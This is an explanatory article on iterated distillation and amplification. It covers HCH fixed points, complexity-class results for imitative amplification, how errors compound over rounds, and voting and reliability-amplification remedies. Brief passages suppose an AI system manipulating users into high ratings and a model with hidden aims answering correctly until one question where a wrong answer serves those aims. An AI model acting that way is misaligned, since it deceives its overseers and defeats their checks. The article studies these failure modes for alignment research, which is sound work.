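# Can iterated distillation and amplification be proved to work, or proved impossible, in a simple model?

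## The training loop and the two questions about it

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a method for training an AI system on tasks that no person can carry out or judge unaided. A human overseer answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones, giving those to copies of the system, and combining the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answers directly, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved system. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave it a notation and a first implementation.

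Developers want such a loop because many tasks lack a good training signal, meaning a measure of how well the system is doing. A program can count the score in Go, and a person can label photographs. But nobody can reliably grade a plan for a city's transit system, and waiting to see how the plan turns out yields about one data point every ten years. Developers then fall back on a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and his co-authors warn that a system trained hard on that proxy may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

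IDA builds the missing training signal out of small pieces. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person given part of a task can identify its smaller parts, and that a person can do the smallest parts alone. For example, someone who cannot secure a large computer network can still judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

### One question, answered by halves

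One of the tasks in the 2018 experiments shows the whole mechanism. A permutation σ is a rule that rearranges N positions, as a fixed shuffle rearranges a deck of cards. Write σᵏ(x) for the place where the card at position x ends up after k shuffles. The overseer H is here a short program. It can look up the effect of a single shuffle, and it contains one rule for breaking up larger questions:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

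Suppose the question is about 13 shuffles. H asks the model X where x lands after 6 shuffles and gets a position y. It asks X where y lands after 6 shuffles and gets z. Then it looks up where one more shuffle takes z, and that is the answer. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this composite of H and several calls to X, and producing an answer this way is amplification. Distillation is the step that follows: a single fast model learns, from many examples, to reproduce the composite's answers. With X_i for the model after round i, the loop is

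X_{i+1} = Distill(Amplify^H(X_i)).

The starting model X_0 answers at random, so H gets no useful help in the first round. H can still handle 2 or 3 shuffles by lookups alone, and X_1 learns those answers. In the second round, H can use X_1 to handle up to 7 shuffles. If every step works perfectly, X_i covers all k up to 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1, so five rounds are enough to reach 63 shuffles without anyone supplying the right answer for 63.

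The same rule would work without any learning, but slowly. Applying it recursively to a question about k shuffles takes k separate lookups. Distillation avoids this recursion because each training example takes two calls to the current model and at most one lookup, and the finished model answers in one call.

In the pseudocode of Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the same human H appears in every round, and only the assistants improve. The sharp division into rounds is a simplification that makes proofs easier. Christiano, in a comment printed in Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, expects the iteration to run in parallel with ordinary training and to take no longer.

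### The intended limit

With perfect distillation, X_1 answers as H would alone, X_2 answers as H would with helpers like X_1, and so on. If H makes two calls per question, X_i behaves like a team of 2ⁱ − 1 copies of H, arranged as a tree in which each member consults two below. The ideal endpoint of this process is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines it as a person answering questions with access to a machine that exactly imitates how that person would answer with access to the same machine.

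Nobody can run HCH for a real person, since the tree is infinitely deep, but it serves as a target. It replaces the vague question of whether the loop ends somewhere good with two more precise ones, whether HCH gives good answers and whether the X_i approach HCH. HCH is a fixed point, a model that amplification leaves unchanged: X = Amplify^H(X). A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that this equation may have many solutions, some of them odd.

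### The missing reward

A very similar loop has worked well in board games. Expert iteration, the method behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, also alternates between a slow, strong process and a fast imitation of it. The fast part is a neural network that proposes moves. The slow part is a tree search that uses the network many times to look ahead, which finds better moves than the network alone. The network learns to predict the moves the search chooses, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger.

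In Go, the rules determine who wins, and the search optimizes for that result. IDA has no such external objective. How H splits questions and combines the replies implicitly defines what counts as a good answer, and for a human overseer that includes value judgments. OpenAI described expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal, and IDA as building one from scratch.

Because of this difference, a proof about expert iteration can use the score, while a proof about IDA has to start from properties of H. Suppose a mistake in the shuffle program makes H leave out the last lookup whenever k is odd. The loop still settles on a model, but that model answers the question about 13 shuffles with the position after 8. Nothing inside the loop detects the error, though an outside check, such as a program that performs the shuffles one at a time, would expose it at once.

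### A strategy, or an argument that none exists

In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano writes that he wants either a scalable alignment strategy or a clear argument that scalable alignment is impossible. The strategy would have to meet the long-term goal he gives in *Prize for probable problems*, which is to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. Such a safe method is called competitive if it needs only slightly more resources than the unsafe method it would replace.

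He also argued for studying simplified versions of the problem even if they turn out to have no solution. His example was an imaginary box that uses little computation to find the best input to any function. Working on such cases gives practice in making impossibility arguments and shows what a solution to the harder, realistic problem would have to look like. It also gives a sense of what a realistic impossibility result might look like, including whether it would be strong enough to guide anyone's actions or persuade a sceptic.

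Christiano's *My research methodology* describes how he proposes an algorithm, looks for any plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, and repeats. If every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second "victory condition". He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story, which is a lower standard than a theorem. He did not expect a literal proof of safety. He was optimistic partly because he had observed that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear picture of why there is none.

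One reader of the toy-model post objected that aligned AI might be impossible without there being any short argument that shows it. Proving that no aligned design exists requires showing that every possible design has a flaw. Cryptographers face the same kind of task when they ask whether any cipher faster than some limit can be secure, and they generally cannot answer it. Christiano replied that impossible design problems often do come with such an argument, but granted that this one might not. The objection is a good reason not to treat a lack of impossibility theorems as evidence that the loop works.

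Researchers are still pursuing the two-sided question after the end of the original research programme. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, now works mainly on estimating from a network's internal workings how often it will behave catastrophically, but it still wants good toy examples on simple models of computation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, seeks both formal guarantees and impossibility results for scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of capable systems by people or weaker systems. The institute sees a practical need for this work. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on behalf of its alignment team, Pfau called existing methods inadequate for the job even if one ignores the risk of deceptive models.

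### Time, memory and the exact questions

To state the two questions exactly, we need three terms from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. All three measure computation relative to n, the written length of the question being answered.

Polynomial time, or P, is the class of problems solvable in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵, and is the usual stand-in for "feasible". The shuffle problem is in P, although following the card one shuffle at a time can be too slow. That takes k steps, and k can be exponentially large compared with the number of digits needed to write it. But the card returns to its starting place after at most N shuffles, so a program can find the length of that cycle, divide k by it, and follow the card for only the remainder.

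PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory bounded by a fixed power of n. Memory can be reused, so such a computation may run for exponentially many steps. For example, a program can work out who wins a board game of limited length by trying every line of play, one after another, on the same board. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the length of the game is among its hardest problems. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in EXP. P and EXP are provably different, but whether P and PSPACE differ is open, so theorems that depend on the difference have to assume it.

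Every question in a family has a right answer, and the questions of length n are drawn from a fixed distribution. The possibility question is whether the loop can succeed for some family of questions, overseer H and learning procedure, all within polynomial time. It succeeds if it starts from an untrained model, receives no outside labels, and after polynomially many rounds produces a model that errs on at most a chosen share ε of the questions. H must be unable to answer most of the questions alone, since otherwise success would be trivial.

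The impossibility question is whether a barrier can be proved. A barrier is a theorem, possibly resting on a stated assumption, that no method of a given kind can reach a given goal. Here the theorem would be that the loop fails at a named task for every overseer H in some broad class and every efficient learner.

The words "for every" matter because it is easy to prove that the loop fails for some H. An overseer who answers "zero" to everything will train a model that does the same, which is no reason to change plans. The order of the words matters too. "For every H there is a task at which the loop fails" allows each task to have some other overseer who would manage it, while "There is a task at which the loop fails for every H" rules that out. Positive results call for the same care. One H that works on one family of questions refutes the claim that all such loops fail, but proves nothing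 about a human overseer handling economic policy. The answer to both questions can therefore be yes, for different tasks.

### Five conditions for a proof

A proof that the loop works has to establish five things. Most published results establish one or two and assume the rest.

1. The limit is right. HCH itself must answer correctly, which requires that every chain of subquestions ends in questions H can answer alone. *Progress and preservation in IDA* distinguishes this from the weaker demand that each step make the questions easier, since questions can keep getting easier without ever becoming easy enough. The shuffle rule passes because it at least halves k every time. With human overseers the condition is a bold conjecture. Cotra phrases it as a threshold of general ability above which a person with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants could eventually solve anything an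 arbitrarily intelligent system could.

2. Each round improves on the last. The composite of H and X_i must beat X_i alone. Christiano and colleagues stress how little this asks: ten copies working together may be only "10% better" than one and still provide a useful signal. Distillation usually loses something, though, and Nguyen notes that a round pays only if amplification gains more than distillation loses. For a related loop, in which a model trains on its own later attempts at a problem, *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) has an exact version: accuracy a rises if and only if f(1 − a) > b·a, where f is the chance that a retry fixes a wrong answer and b the chance that it breaks a right one.

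3. The learner can learn the amplified answers. This can fail even when every training example is correct. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, give the case of a small neural network that cannot multiply large integers in one call however it is trained. They add that no model whatever can, in general, compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single one. The shuffle problem escapes because it has a shortcut, the cycle, which the tree of subquestions does not reveal. There is also a matter of coverage, since the training questions must include the subquestions H will ask as well as the questions people care about.

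4. Errors stay bounded. An answer about 12 shuffles rests on two answers about 6, and a mistake in either usually spoils it. Small distortions that look harmless in one step can add up over many.

5. The cost is acceptable. The bill includes H's time, the training in every round and the running of the final model. Cotra expects an IDA model to cost about as much to run as any other trained model, because that is all it is, and she leaves the cost of training open.

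### Correct answers and aligned systems

All five conditions concern whether X gives correct answers. The people who proposed IDA also wanted the system to be aligned, which Christiano defines as trying to do what its operator wants. Nguyen gives the example of an AI told to paint a wall for someone who would like it blue. The AI is aligned if its goal is to paint the wall the colour the user wants, even if it guesses the wrong colour or paints badly. Christiano commented on Nguyen's document that IDA "isn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes", only intentional catastrophic actions.

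So an aligned system can still make mistakes. A system can also be misaligned despite an excellent record of right answers, which is more worrying for a theorem of the kind described above. A guarantee that X errs on at most one question in a million doesn't limit which questions those are. Random errors may do little harm. But a model with its own aims could give perfect answers until it met the one question where a wrong answer served those aims, and the guarantee would still hold. A guarantee for every question would rule this out, at least where each question has one right answer, but learning from examples rarely gives guarantees that strong.

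Two of the three properties Cotra requires are that distillation and amplification should each preserve alignment, without introducing "misaligned optimization". Neither property has an agreed mathematical definition, because nobody has yet formally defined what it means for a program to try to do something. Most of the available theorems are therefore about correctness. They bear on alignment only to the extent that someone can argue that, for the given task, a model that answers correctly cannot do harm.

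## What the loop settles on if every step is perfect

Suppose distillation is perfect, so that each new model reproduces the amplified answers exactly, on every possible question. We can then ignore learning and study only how the policy, a complete table of answers to questions, changes at each step. The rule Amplify^H turns one policy into the next: X_{i+1} = Amplify^H(X_i). Whether this rule has exactly one fixed point, and whether the loop reaches it, depends on how H splits questions.

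### When every chain of subquestions ends

A question can be answered without any model if H splits it into subquestions, a fresh copy of H splits each of those, and so on down to questions that H answers alone. Assume that this recursion ends for every question. Then each question q has a longest chain, which starts at q, moves to a subquestion at each step, and ends at a question H answers alone. Let d(q) be the number of questions in this chain, including q. In the shuffle problem, the question about 13 shuffles leads to one about 6 and then to one about 3, which H can look up, so d = 3.

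From round d(q) onwards, the model's answer to q is the one the recursion would give, whatever the starting model X_0. The proof is a simple induction on d(q).

If d(q) = 1, H answers q alone, so the answer is the same in every round.

If d(q) is larger, assume the claim for all questions with shorter chains. H's first subquestion depends only on q, so it is the same as in the recursion. The subquestion's longest chain is shorter than q's, so from round d(q) − 1 on, the model answers it as the recursion would. H's next subquestion depends only on q and that reply, so it is also the same, and the same reasoning applies to it. H therefore sees the same replies as in the recursion and gives the same final answer in round d(q) and every later round.

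Once all the answers have settled, further amplification cannot change them, so they form a fixed point. This fixed point is unique. A loop started from any fixed point Y stays at Y, but it must also reach the recursive answers, so Y must consist of those answers. If no chain has more than D questions, the loop reaches the fixed point within D rounds. After i rounds, the model matches HCH exactly on every question whose chains have at most i questions.

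A unique fixed point can still be wrong. The faulty shuffle program that leaves out a lookup has chains that end, so the loop converges, but to wrong answers. A proof of correctness also needs H to be right about the questions it answers alone, and right about all other questions whenever the replies it receives are right. A second induction along the same chains then shows that every answer is right.

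### Answers that support one another

Commenters discussing market making, a related training scheme, gave a small example of what can happen when chains are circular. A model claims that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. The numbers stand in for much longer equations, where a person can check each algebraic step but not the total.

An example with explicit rules for H shows the problem. When asked for 8 − 5, H asks the model for 2 + 5, gets a reply s, reasons that 5 must be s − 2, and answers 10 − s. When asked for 2 + 5, H asks for 8 − 5, gets a reply r, reasons that 5 must be 8 − r, and answers 10 − r. The algebra is valid in both cases, and a right reply always leads H to a right answer. But a fixed point only has to satisfy r = 10 − s and s = 10 − r, which are the same equation, so any two numbers that add up to 10 will do. The true answers, 3 and 7,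 are one solution, and 2 and 8 are another. The false solutions are spurious fixed points, in which each wrong answer leads H to the other, so further amplification will not correct them.

The loop also might not reach a fixed point. If the untrained model answers 0 to both questions, H's algebra changes both answers to 10 in the first round, back to 0 in the second, and so on forever. In general, if questions and answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many policies, and each one determines the next. The loop must therefore eventually enter a cycle, though this may take an enormous number of rounds. A fixed point is a cycle containing only one policy.

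For some overseers, no deterministic policy stays the same under amplification. Suppose H answers each yes-or-no question by asking the model the same question and giving the opposite answer. Amplification then reverses any definite answer, but it leaves unchanged a model that answers "yes" half the time. A random solution like this always exists when there are finitely many questions and answers and H makes a limited number of calls to the model. The probabilities of H's answers then vary continuously with those of the model's answers, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem amplification must leave some set of probabilities unchanged. A post on *bounded oracle induction* notes that logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, also relies on this theorem. Reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves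 consult the oracle, need Kakutani's more general version.

Training each model on a mixture of several earlier rounds can stop the cycles without making the answers correct. In the arithmetic example, suppose each new model copies the previous model half the time and the amplified answers the other half. After one round it answers 0 or 10 with equal chance, and these proportions never change, but every answer it gives is wrong. If the learner averages the numbers instead, it ends up with 5 and 5, which add up to 10 and so form another spurious fixed point.

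Mixing does not even guarantee that the proportions settle. Suppose H asks the model the same yes-or-no question 101 times and gives whichever reply was rarer. If the model says "yes" a third of the time, "yes" is almost certain to be the rarer reply, so H answers "yes". An equal mixture of the old and new answers then contains "yes" two thirds of the time, and the next round brings it back to one third. The example is unrealistic, but it rules out any general theorem that mixing makes the loop converge.

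If H's rules allow many fixed points, the one the loop settles on depends on the starting model, the order of the training questions and chance. There is no reason to expect these factors to favour true answers.

### Budgets and simpler questions

An obvious fix is to give each question a budget that shrinks with every call. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains that the budget must not grow, because a program that could raise its own time limit exponentially with each call could eventually simulate any program.

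With a shrinking budget, every chain ends and the fixed point is unique. The answer can still be wrong, because a smaller budget doesn't make the question easier for the last copy of H. Suppose H is asked for 100 + 100 with a budget of 3, and asks for 2 × 100 with a budget of 2. The next copy of H asks for 100 + 100 again, with a budget of 1. The last copy cannot ask anybody, so it guesses 150, and the other copies pass that guess back up. A larger budget only repeats the same two questions more times, so the subquestions have to get easier as their budgets shrink.

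That is a reasonable requirement for arithmetic and simple algorithms. Training can start with the smallest cases and then use their correct answers to get larger cases right. H can also favour arguments that build up from smaller cases over arguments that work down from larger ones, since a partly trained model is more likely to be right about the small cases. But many questions have no agreed simpler case. It is hard to identify a smaller version of a question about foreign policy, let alone show that every chain of such questions ends in one that can be answered reliably.

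### What a perfect loop can compute

When the chains do end, the fixed point can be far more capable than H alone. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) measures the gap. It treats H as a polynomial-time program and places no limit on the model's power. H can call the model during training, and each call counts as one step, however much computation the answer would take.

Under the post's central definition, a training scheme accesses a class of yes-or-no problems if, for every problem in the class, there is a strategy for H such that every model with the lowest possible loss (the score that training pushes down) under that strategy answers the problem correctly. In imitative amplification, Hubinger's name for the kind of loop described here, the loss is the average of −log M(q)|H(q, M) over a distribution that includes every question. Here M(q)|H(q, M) is the probability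 that model M gives to the answer H would produce with M's help. The lowest possible loss is zero, and M reaches it only if M(q) = H(q, M) for every q, so the optimal models are exactly the fixed points.

The strategy may differ from one problem to the next, so these proofs do not show that any single overseer is good at everything. H may also be unable to check the result. Hubinger claims only that the answer is right if the model is optimal.

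**PSPACE.** Hubinger's H acts as a clerk for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape make up its configuration, which determines everything it does next. H follows two rules:

- Given the original problem, ask the model what the machine will eventually answer from its starting configuration, and pass on the reply.
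- Given a configuration, work out one step by hand. If the machine has now accepted or rejected, report that. Otherwise ask the model about the new configuration, and pass on the reply.

A machine for a PSPACE problem uses polynomially many cells, so the whole tape fits into a question that H has time to copy. We can prove that the answers are right by induction on the number of steps left. H sees the result directly when one step is left. When more steps are left, H passes on the model's answer about the next configuration, which is right by the induction hypothesis. The model's answers can be arbitrary for configurations from which the machine runs forever. These don't affect the answers about computations that halt, because a halting computation never passes through such a configuration.

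A machine solving a problem in EXP may run for exponentially many steps and fill an exponentially long tape, which H could not read. A commenter on Hubinger's post sketched a solution in which H asks only about single cells at single moments. Hubinger, who was already working on a similar argument, agreed and published a full proof.

There, H asks two kinds of question about the machine at time t. The first is what state it is in and which symbol is under its head. The second is which symbol lies j cells away from the head. H can answer either from a few facts about time t − 1. For example, the state and the symbol under the head at time t depend only on the previous state, the previous symbol under the head and the symbols on either side of it. At time 0, H reads the answer off the starting configuration. To solve the original problem, H asks for the machine's state at a time by which it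 must have halted. That time can be exponentially large, but it has few enough digits for H to write down.

**Pointers.** Both proofs use what Hubinger calls weak HCH, in which questions and answers are ordinary text. Strong HCH also allows pointers, which are short references to texts of any length, and those texts may contain further pointers. H can then represent the tape as two linked lists that meet at the head. Moving one step changes only a few links, so H never has to copy the tape, and the limit on memory disappears. Strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that some program solves in finite time. This requires storage that never runs out of room or corrupts its contents. No real computer could provide it, because even the pointers would need arbitrarily many digits to tell all the storage locations apart.

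The results for ordinary text also hold for some other schemes. If H rates the model's answers instead of supplying them, H can work out the amplified answer and score the model's answer by how close it is to that. Optimal models then solve the same problems as when H supplies the answers.

### Deep and shallow decompositions

These theorems about fixed points do not give the number of rounds needed to reach them. By the induction above, a perfect loop needs as many rounds as its longest chain has questions, and Hubinger's chains are as long as the computation they simulate. A machine whose configuration fits into 100 bits can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps before it halts. At one round per second, that many rounds would take about 4 × 10²² years.

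For PSPACE, the shuffle rule gives a much better decomposition, which Hubinger's proof does not include. Suppose H is asked which configuration the machine reaches 2ᵏ steps after configuration C. H asks for the configuration 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps after C, receives D, and asks for the configuration 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps after D. Each call halves the number of steps, and H works out a single step by hand. The 100-bit machine now needs about a hundred rounds. Since polynomial memory allows at most exponentially many configurations, polynomially many rounds are enough for every problem in PSPACE.

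If H is a polynomial-time program and the chains are polynomially long, the loop can solve only problems in PSPACE, because a computer can carry out the whole recursion while keeping one chain in memory at a time. A problem in EXP but outside PSPACE, if there is one, therefore needs longer chains, however H splits it. Even with longer chains, the loop can solve only problems in EXP if every question is a text of polynomial length. Only exponentially many such texts exist, and a chain that ends never contains the same question twice, so a computer can fill in the table of answers round by round in exponential time.

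| How H splits the computation | Longest chain | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Into two halves of equal length | Polynomial | PSPACE |
| One step at a time, with the whole tape in the question | Up to exponential | PSPACE |
| One step at a time, asking about single cells | Up to exponential | EXP |
| One step at a time, with pointers to the tape | No common limit | All of R |

Only the loop in the first row could finish in a feasible number of rounds. Even there, the final model must give in one call an answer that may summarize exponentially many steps, and its ability to do so is part of the assumption that distillation is perfect.

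### Whether the limit tells us anything about real machines

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that these classes are too large. The commenter argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, but amplification and its relatives would solve such problems at their optimum, so nobody can build a machine that implements the optimum. The existing safety arguments for these schemes are about the optimum, so on this view they do not show that any machine we could train would be safe.

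The commenter noted that this relies on the unproved assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. The later result about EXP does not need that assumption. Another participant protested that ordinary computers can solve problems outside P given enough time, and the objector replied that "can" meant "can in practice".

Another reply was that the polynomial-time human is only an analogy. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is thought to lie outside P, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. One commenter suggested that an AI might estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine design better than people can because it finds a fast algorithm that nobody had written. A safe way to get that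 kind of help would be valuable even if the system never solved a problem outside P.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah defended the proofs while accepting that they do not apply directly to reality. Shah compared them with convergence proofs in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from rewards. Those proofs also rest on assumptions that fail in practice, but Shah has much more faith in an algorithm that started with such a proof and was then changed based on experience than in one that never had a proof.

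The objection is sound for the overseers in Hubinger's proofs, who were chosen to make the fixed point as powerful as possible, but it does not cover every overseer. The fixed point of the shuffle rule, for example, is in P, and a short program can implement it. Whether a real model can reach the optimum depends on H and on the family of questions, so anyone who makes a safety argument about HCH has to show that a real model could match that particular HCH. Shah's comparison supports the objection less than it seems to, because a convergence proof shows that a procedure reaches the optimum, while Hubinger's theorems only describe the optimum. The induction on chains is closer to what Shah has in mind. According to another reply in the thread, arguments about the optimum may not carry over to real models, so researchers need guarantees that also hold away from it.

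### Trust in later stages

Logical induction offers one such guarantee, for a different kind of reasoner. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises the probabilities as computation continues. The algorithm simulates a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. By the theory's standard, the prices are reasonable if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

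A reasoner that meets this standard provably defers to its own later opinions. Roughly, if it expects to be confident of a statement in the future, it is already confident of it now. HCH has no counterpart to this theorem. The definition of amplification does not imply that X_{i+1} is better than X_i, or that H would have reason to think it is.

Abram Demski, comparing HCH with logical induction, describes HCH as a freeze-frame of the longer process. However many copies of H the tree contains, none of them learns a better way of splitting questions. Demski models HCH as a reflective oracle with limits on the time for each call and the total number of calls, much as a person in HCH might have an hour per question and a fixed allowance of subquestions. A version of logical induction built on such oracles is already at a fixed point of self-consultation on each day of trading, but it still improves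 from one day to the next by giving more weight to the traders whose answers turned out well.

That improvement requires feedback, which the market eventually gets on some of its answers. IDA has no such outside check. A commenter on Demski's comparison described the choice as between trial and error, which works in the end, and deliberation, which may not work at all. Trial and error rewards whatever meets its standard, whether or not people want it, and a trader with its own aims could do damage several times before its losses removed its influence. With deliberation, the person who starts the process at least supplies the values. Demski thinks the two are less distinct, because both involve weighing hypotheses against evidence.

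Nobody knows how to extend the theorem to a human overseer. HCH only requires asking a person questions and recording the answers, whereas logical induction has to work directly on the reasoner's beliefs. Demski suggests looking for assumptions about H that would be sufficient for the theorem to carry over, such as that a person who thinks for long enough will notice and fix any inconsistency an efficient program could exploit.

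## How errors grow from one round to the next

Any real model gets some questions wrong, and in IDA those mistakes can make some of the next model's training answers wrong too. One way the approach could fail, Christiano wrote in *Prize for probable problems*, is that amplification may magnify some kinds of error that are hard to control.

### How the mistakes add up

Let ε_i be the share of wrong answers X_i gives to the questions it should have learned by round i. Suppose H asks for at most b subanswers and answers correctly whenever all of them are correct. The chance that at least one subanswer is wrong is at most bε_i, since the chance that any of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Distillation then adds an error of at most η, the share of questions on which the new model fails to copy the amplified answer. This gives

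ε_{i+1} ≤ bε_i + η.

H works alone in the first round, so ε_1 ≤ η. With b = 2, as in the shuffle problem, the bound after i rounds is (2ⁱ − 1)η. X_i stands in for a tree that also contains 2ⁱ − 1 copies of H, so the bound amounts to one distillation error per copy.

If η is 0.1%, the bound is 0.1% after the first round and rises to 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5%, 3.1% and 6.3% over the next five. It reaches 51.1% after nine rounds and 102.3% after ten, at which point it guarantees nothing. Better training that cuts η to a tenth allows only about three more rounds. Predicting a 100-bit machine by repeated halving takes about a hundred rounds, so η would have to be below about 10⁻³² to keep the final error under 1%.

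Splitting the questions differently does not avoid this, because the error bound depends on how many trained answers the final answer relies on. H could answer a question about 63 shuffles by asking about 62 and adding one. Each question then needs only one subanswer, but the process takes 63 rounds and the bound is 6.3%. Halving takes five rounds and gives a bound of 3.1%.

The real error can be lower than the bound, though often not by much. According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), when steps must all succeed and their errors are independent, their chances of success multiply. After ten rounds, 1,023 answers must all be right, and if each has a 99.9% chance of being right, this happens 36% of the time. A wrong subanswer does no harm in some tasks, but in the shuffle problem it makes the final answer wrong unless a second mistake corrects it, because a shuffle never sends two cards to the same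 place.

### Majority votes

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by using several of them. Suppose H works out each answer three times, with separate calls to the model, and takes the majority. Each attempt is wrong with probability at most bε_i. If the attempts fail independently, both attempts in any given pair are wrong with probability at most (bε_i)². There are three pairs, so

ε_{i+1} ≤ 3(bε_i)² + η.

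With b = 2 and η = 0.1%, the error now settles at about 0.101% and stays there. Even a model with an error of 8% would return to that level, but above about 8.2% the bound grows again. A stable level exists only if η is below 1/48, or about 2.1%. Each training example takes six calls to the model instead of two, but the number of calls does not multiply from round to round, because distillation trains the model to reproduce the result of the whole vote in a single call.

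This depends on the three attempts failing independently. A deterministic model repeats its mistake, so the vote changes nothing. Making the model's answers random helps only if the mistakes are random too. If a model has a 1% chance of error on every question, a three-way vote reduces its error rate to 0.03%. If it always fails on the same 1% of questions, the error rate stays at 1%. Voting increases errors on questions the model usually gets wrong, raising a 60% failure rate to 65%. For questions with two possible answers, Aksu proves that as the number of votes grows, the majority converges on the right answer if each vote is right more than half the time, and on the wrong answer if each is right less than half the time.

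Language models tend to repeat their mistakes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models predicted each person's vote five times. Claude gave the same prediction all five times for more than 99% of voters. Using five predictions instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-represented group.

Combining different models does not reliably solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model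 of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models. In that statistical model, when errors are positively correlated, some error remains however large the committee is.

Voting can still work very well when the steps are small enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. For each move, their system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

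pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 99% and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the system solves the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The system also discarded responses with problems such as bad formatting, which the researchers took as a sign of correlated errors. They fixed the division into steps in advance and did not retrain the model on the results, so the experiment supports voting but does not test the whole loop. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) derives a recursion over depth in which the error also shrinks to a floor near zero, and notes that the million-step system has the same structure as this recursion but a different mechanism.

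In IDA, H can try to make separate attempts at a question produce different mistakes by splitting it in different ways, for example by treating 12 shuffles as 6 + 6, 5 + 7 and 4 + 8. For random self-reducible problems, H can choose the subquestions so that separate attempts provably fail independently, even with a deterministic model, but this independence is not guaranteed in general.

Training three networks in each round helps for a while. If they all learn from the same amplified answers, only their copying mistakes can be independent, and a wrong training answer reaches all three. Let a_i be the share of wrong training answers in round i. If H takes a vote on each of two subanswers, then

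a_{i+1} ≤ 2(a_i + 3η²).

The vote reduces the error added in each round from η to 3η², but the existing error still doubles every round. With η at 0.1%, the guarantee lasts for 18 rounds instead of nine.

### Reliability amplification

A majority vote needs answers that match, as card positions do, but two good plans for a transit system may have little in common. In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification for such tasks. He imagined a pool of agents, each adversarial with probability ε and otherwise benign. Three agents from this pool discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

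The probability that at least two of the three agents are adversarial is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The probability that exactly one is adversarial is about 3ε. In that case, a random choice among the proposals would pick the adversarial agent's proposal a third of the time, so the overall failure probability would be about ε, no better than with a single agent. But if benign agents can recognise good proposals even slightly better than chance, the failure probability falls below ε, and repeating the procedure may reduce it further.

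The benign agents must be able to agree on something. In Christiano's example, each agent chooses at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure gets the chance of a bad answer below 1%. The agents also need similar abilities, since one very capable adversary could steer two weaker agents. Their discussion takes time that they could have spent on the problem.

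This creates a trade-off. Suppose one round of ordinary amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the error by R′, while one step of reliability amplification divides the error by R and costs capability Δ. Keeping the error constant takes log R′ / log R reliability steps per round, so the loop makes progress only if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if a round doubles the error and a reliability step cuts it to a tenth, H needs about three reliability steps for every ten rounds. Each step must then reduce capability by less than about 3.3 rounds add. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain. He wrote that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent from weak ones.

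His definition requires a benign agent to behave well on every input, so it covers agents that fail at random but not agents that all fail on the same questions. He treats failures on particular inputs as a separate problem, security amplification. One reader of the proposal pointed out that on a question where most agents fail, the vote makes failure more likely. Another noted that three identical agents are no more useful than one. Distillation normally produces a single network, so IDA needs another source of variety for this method to help.

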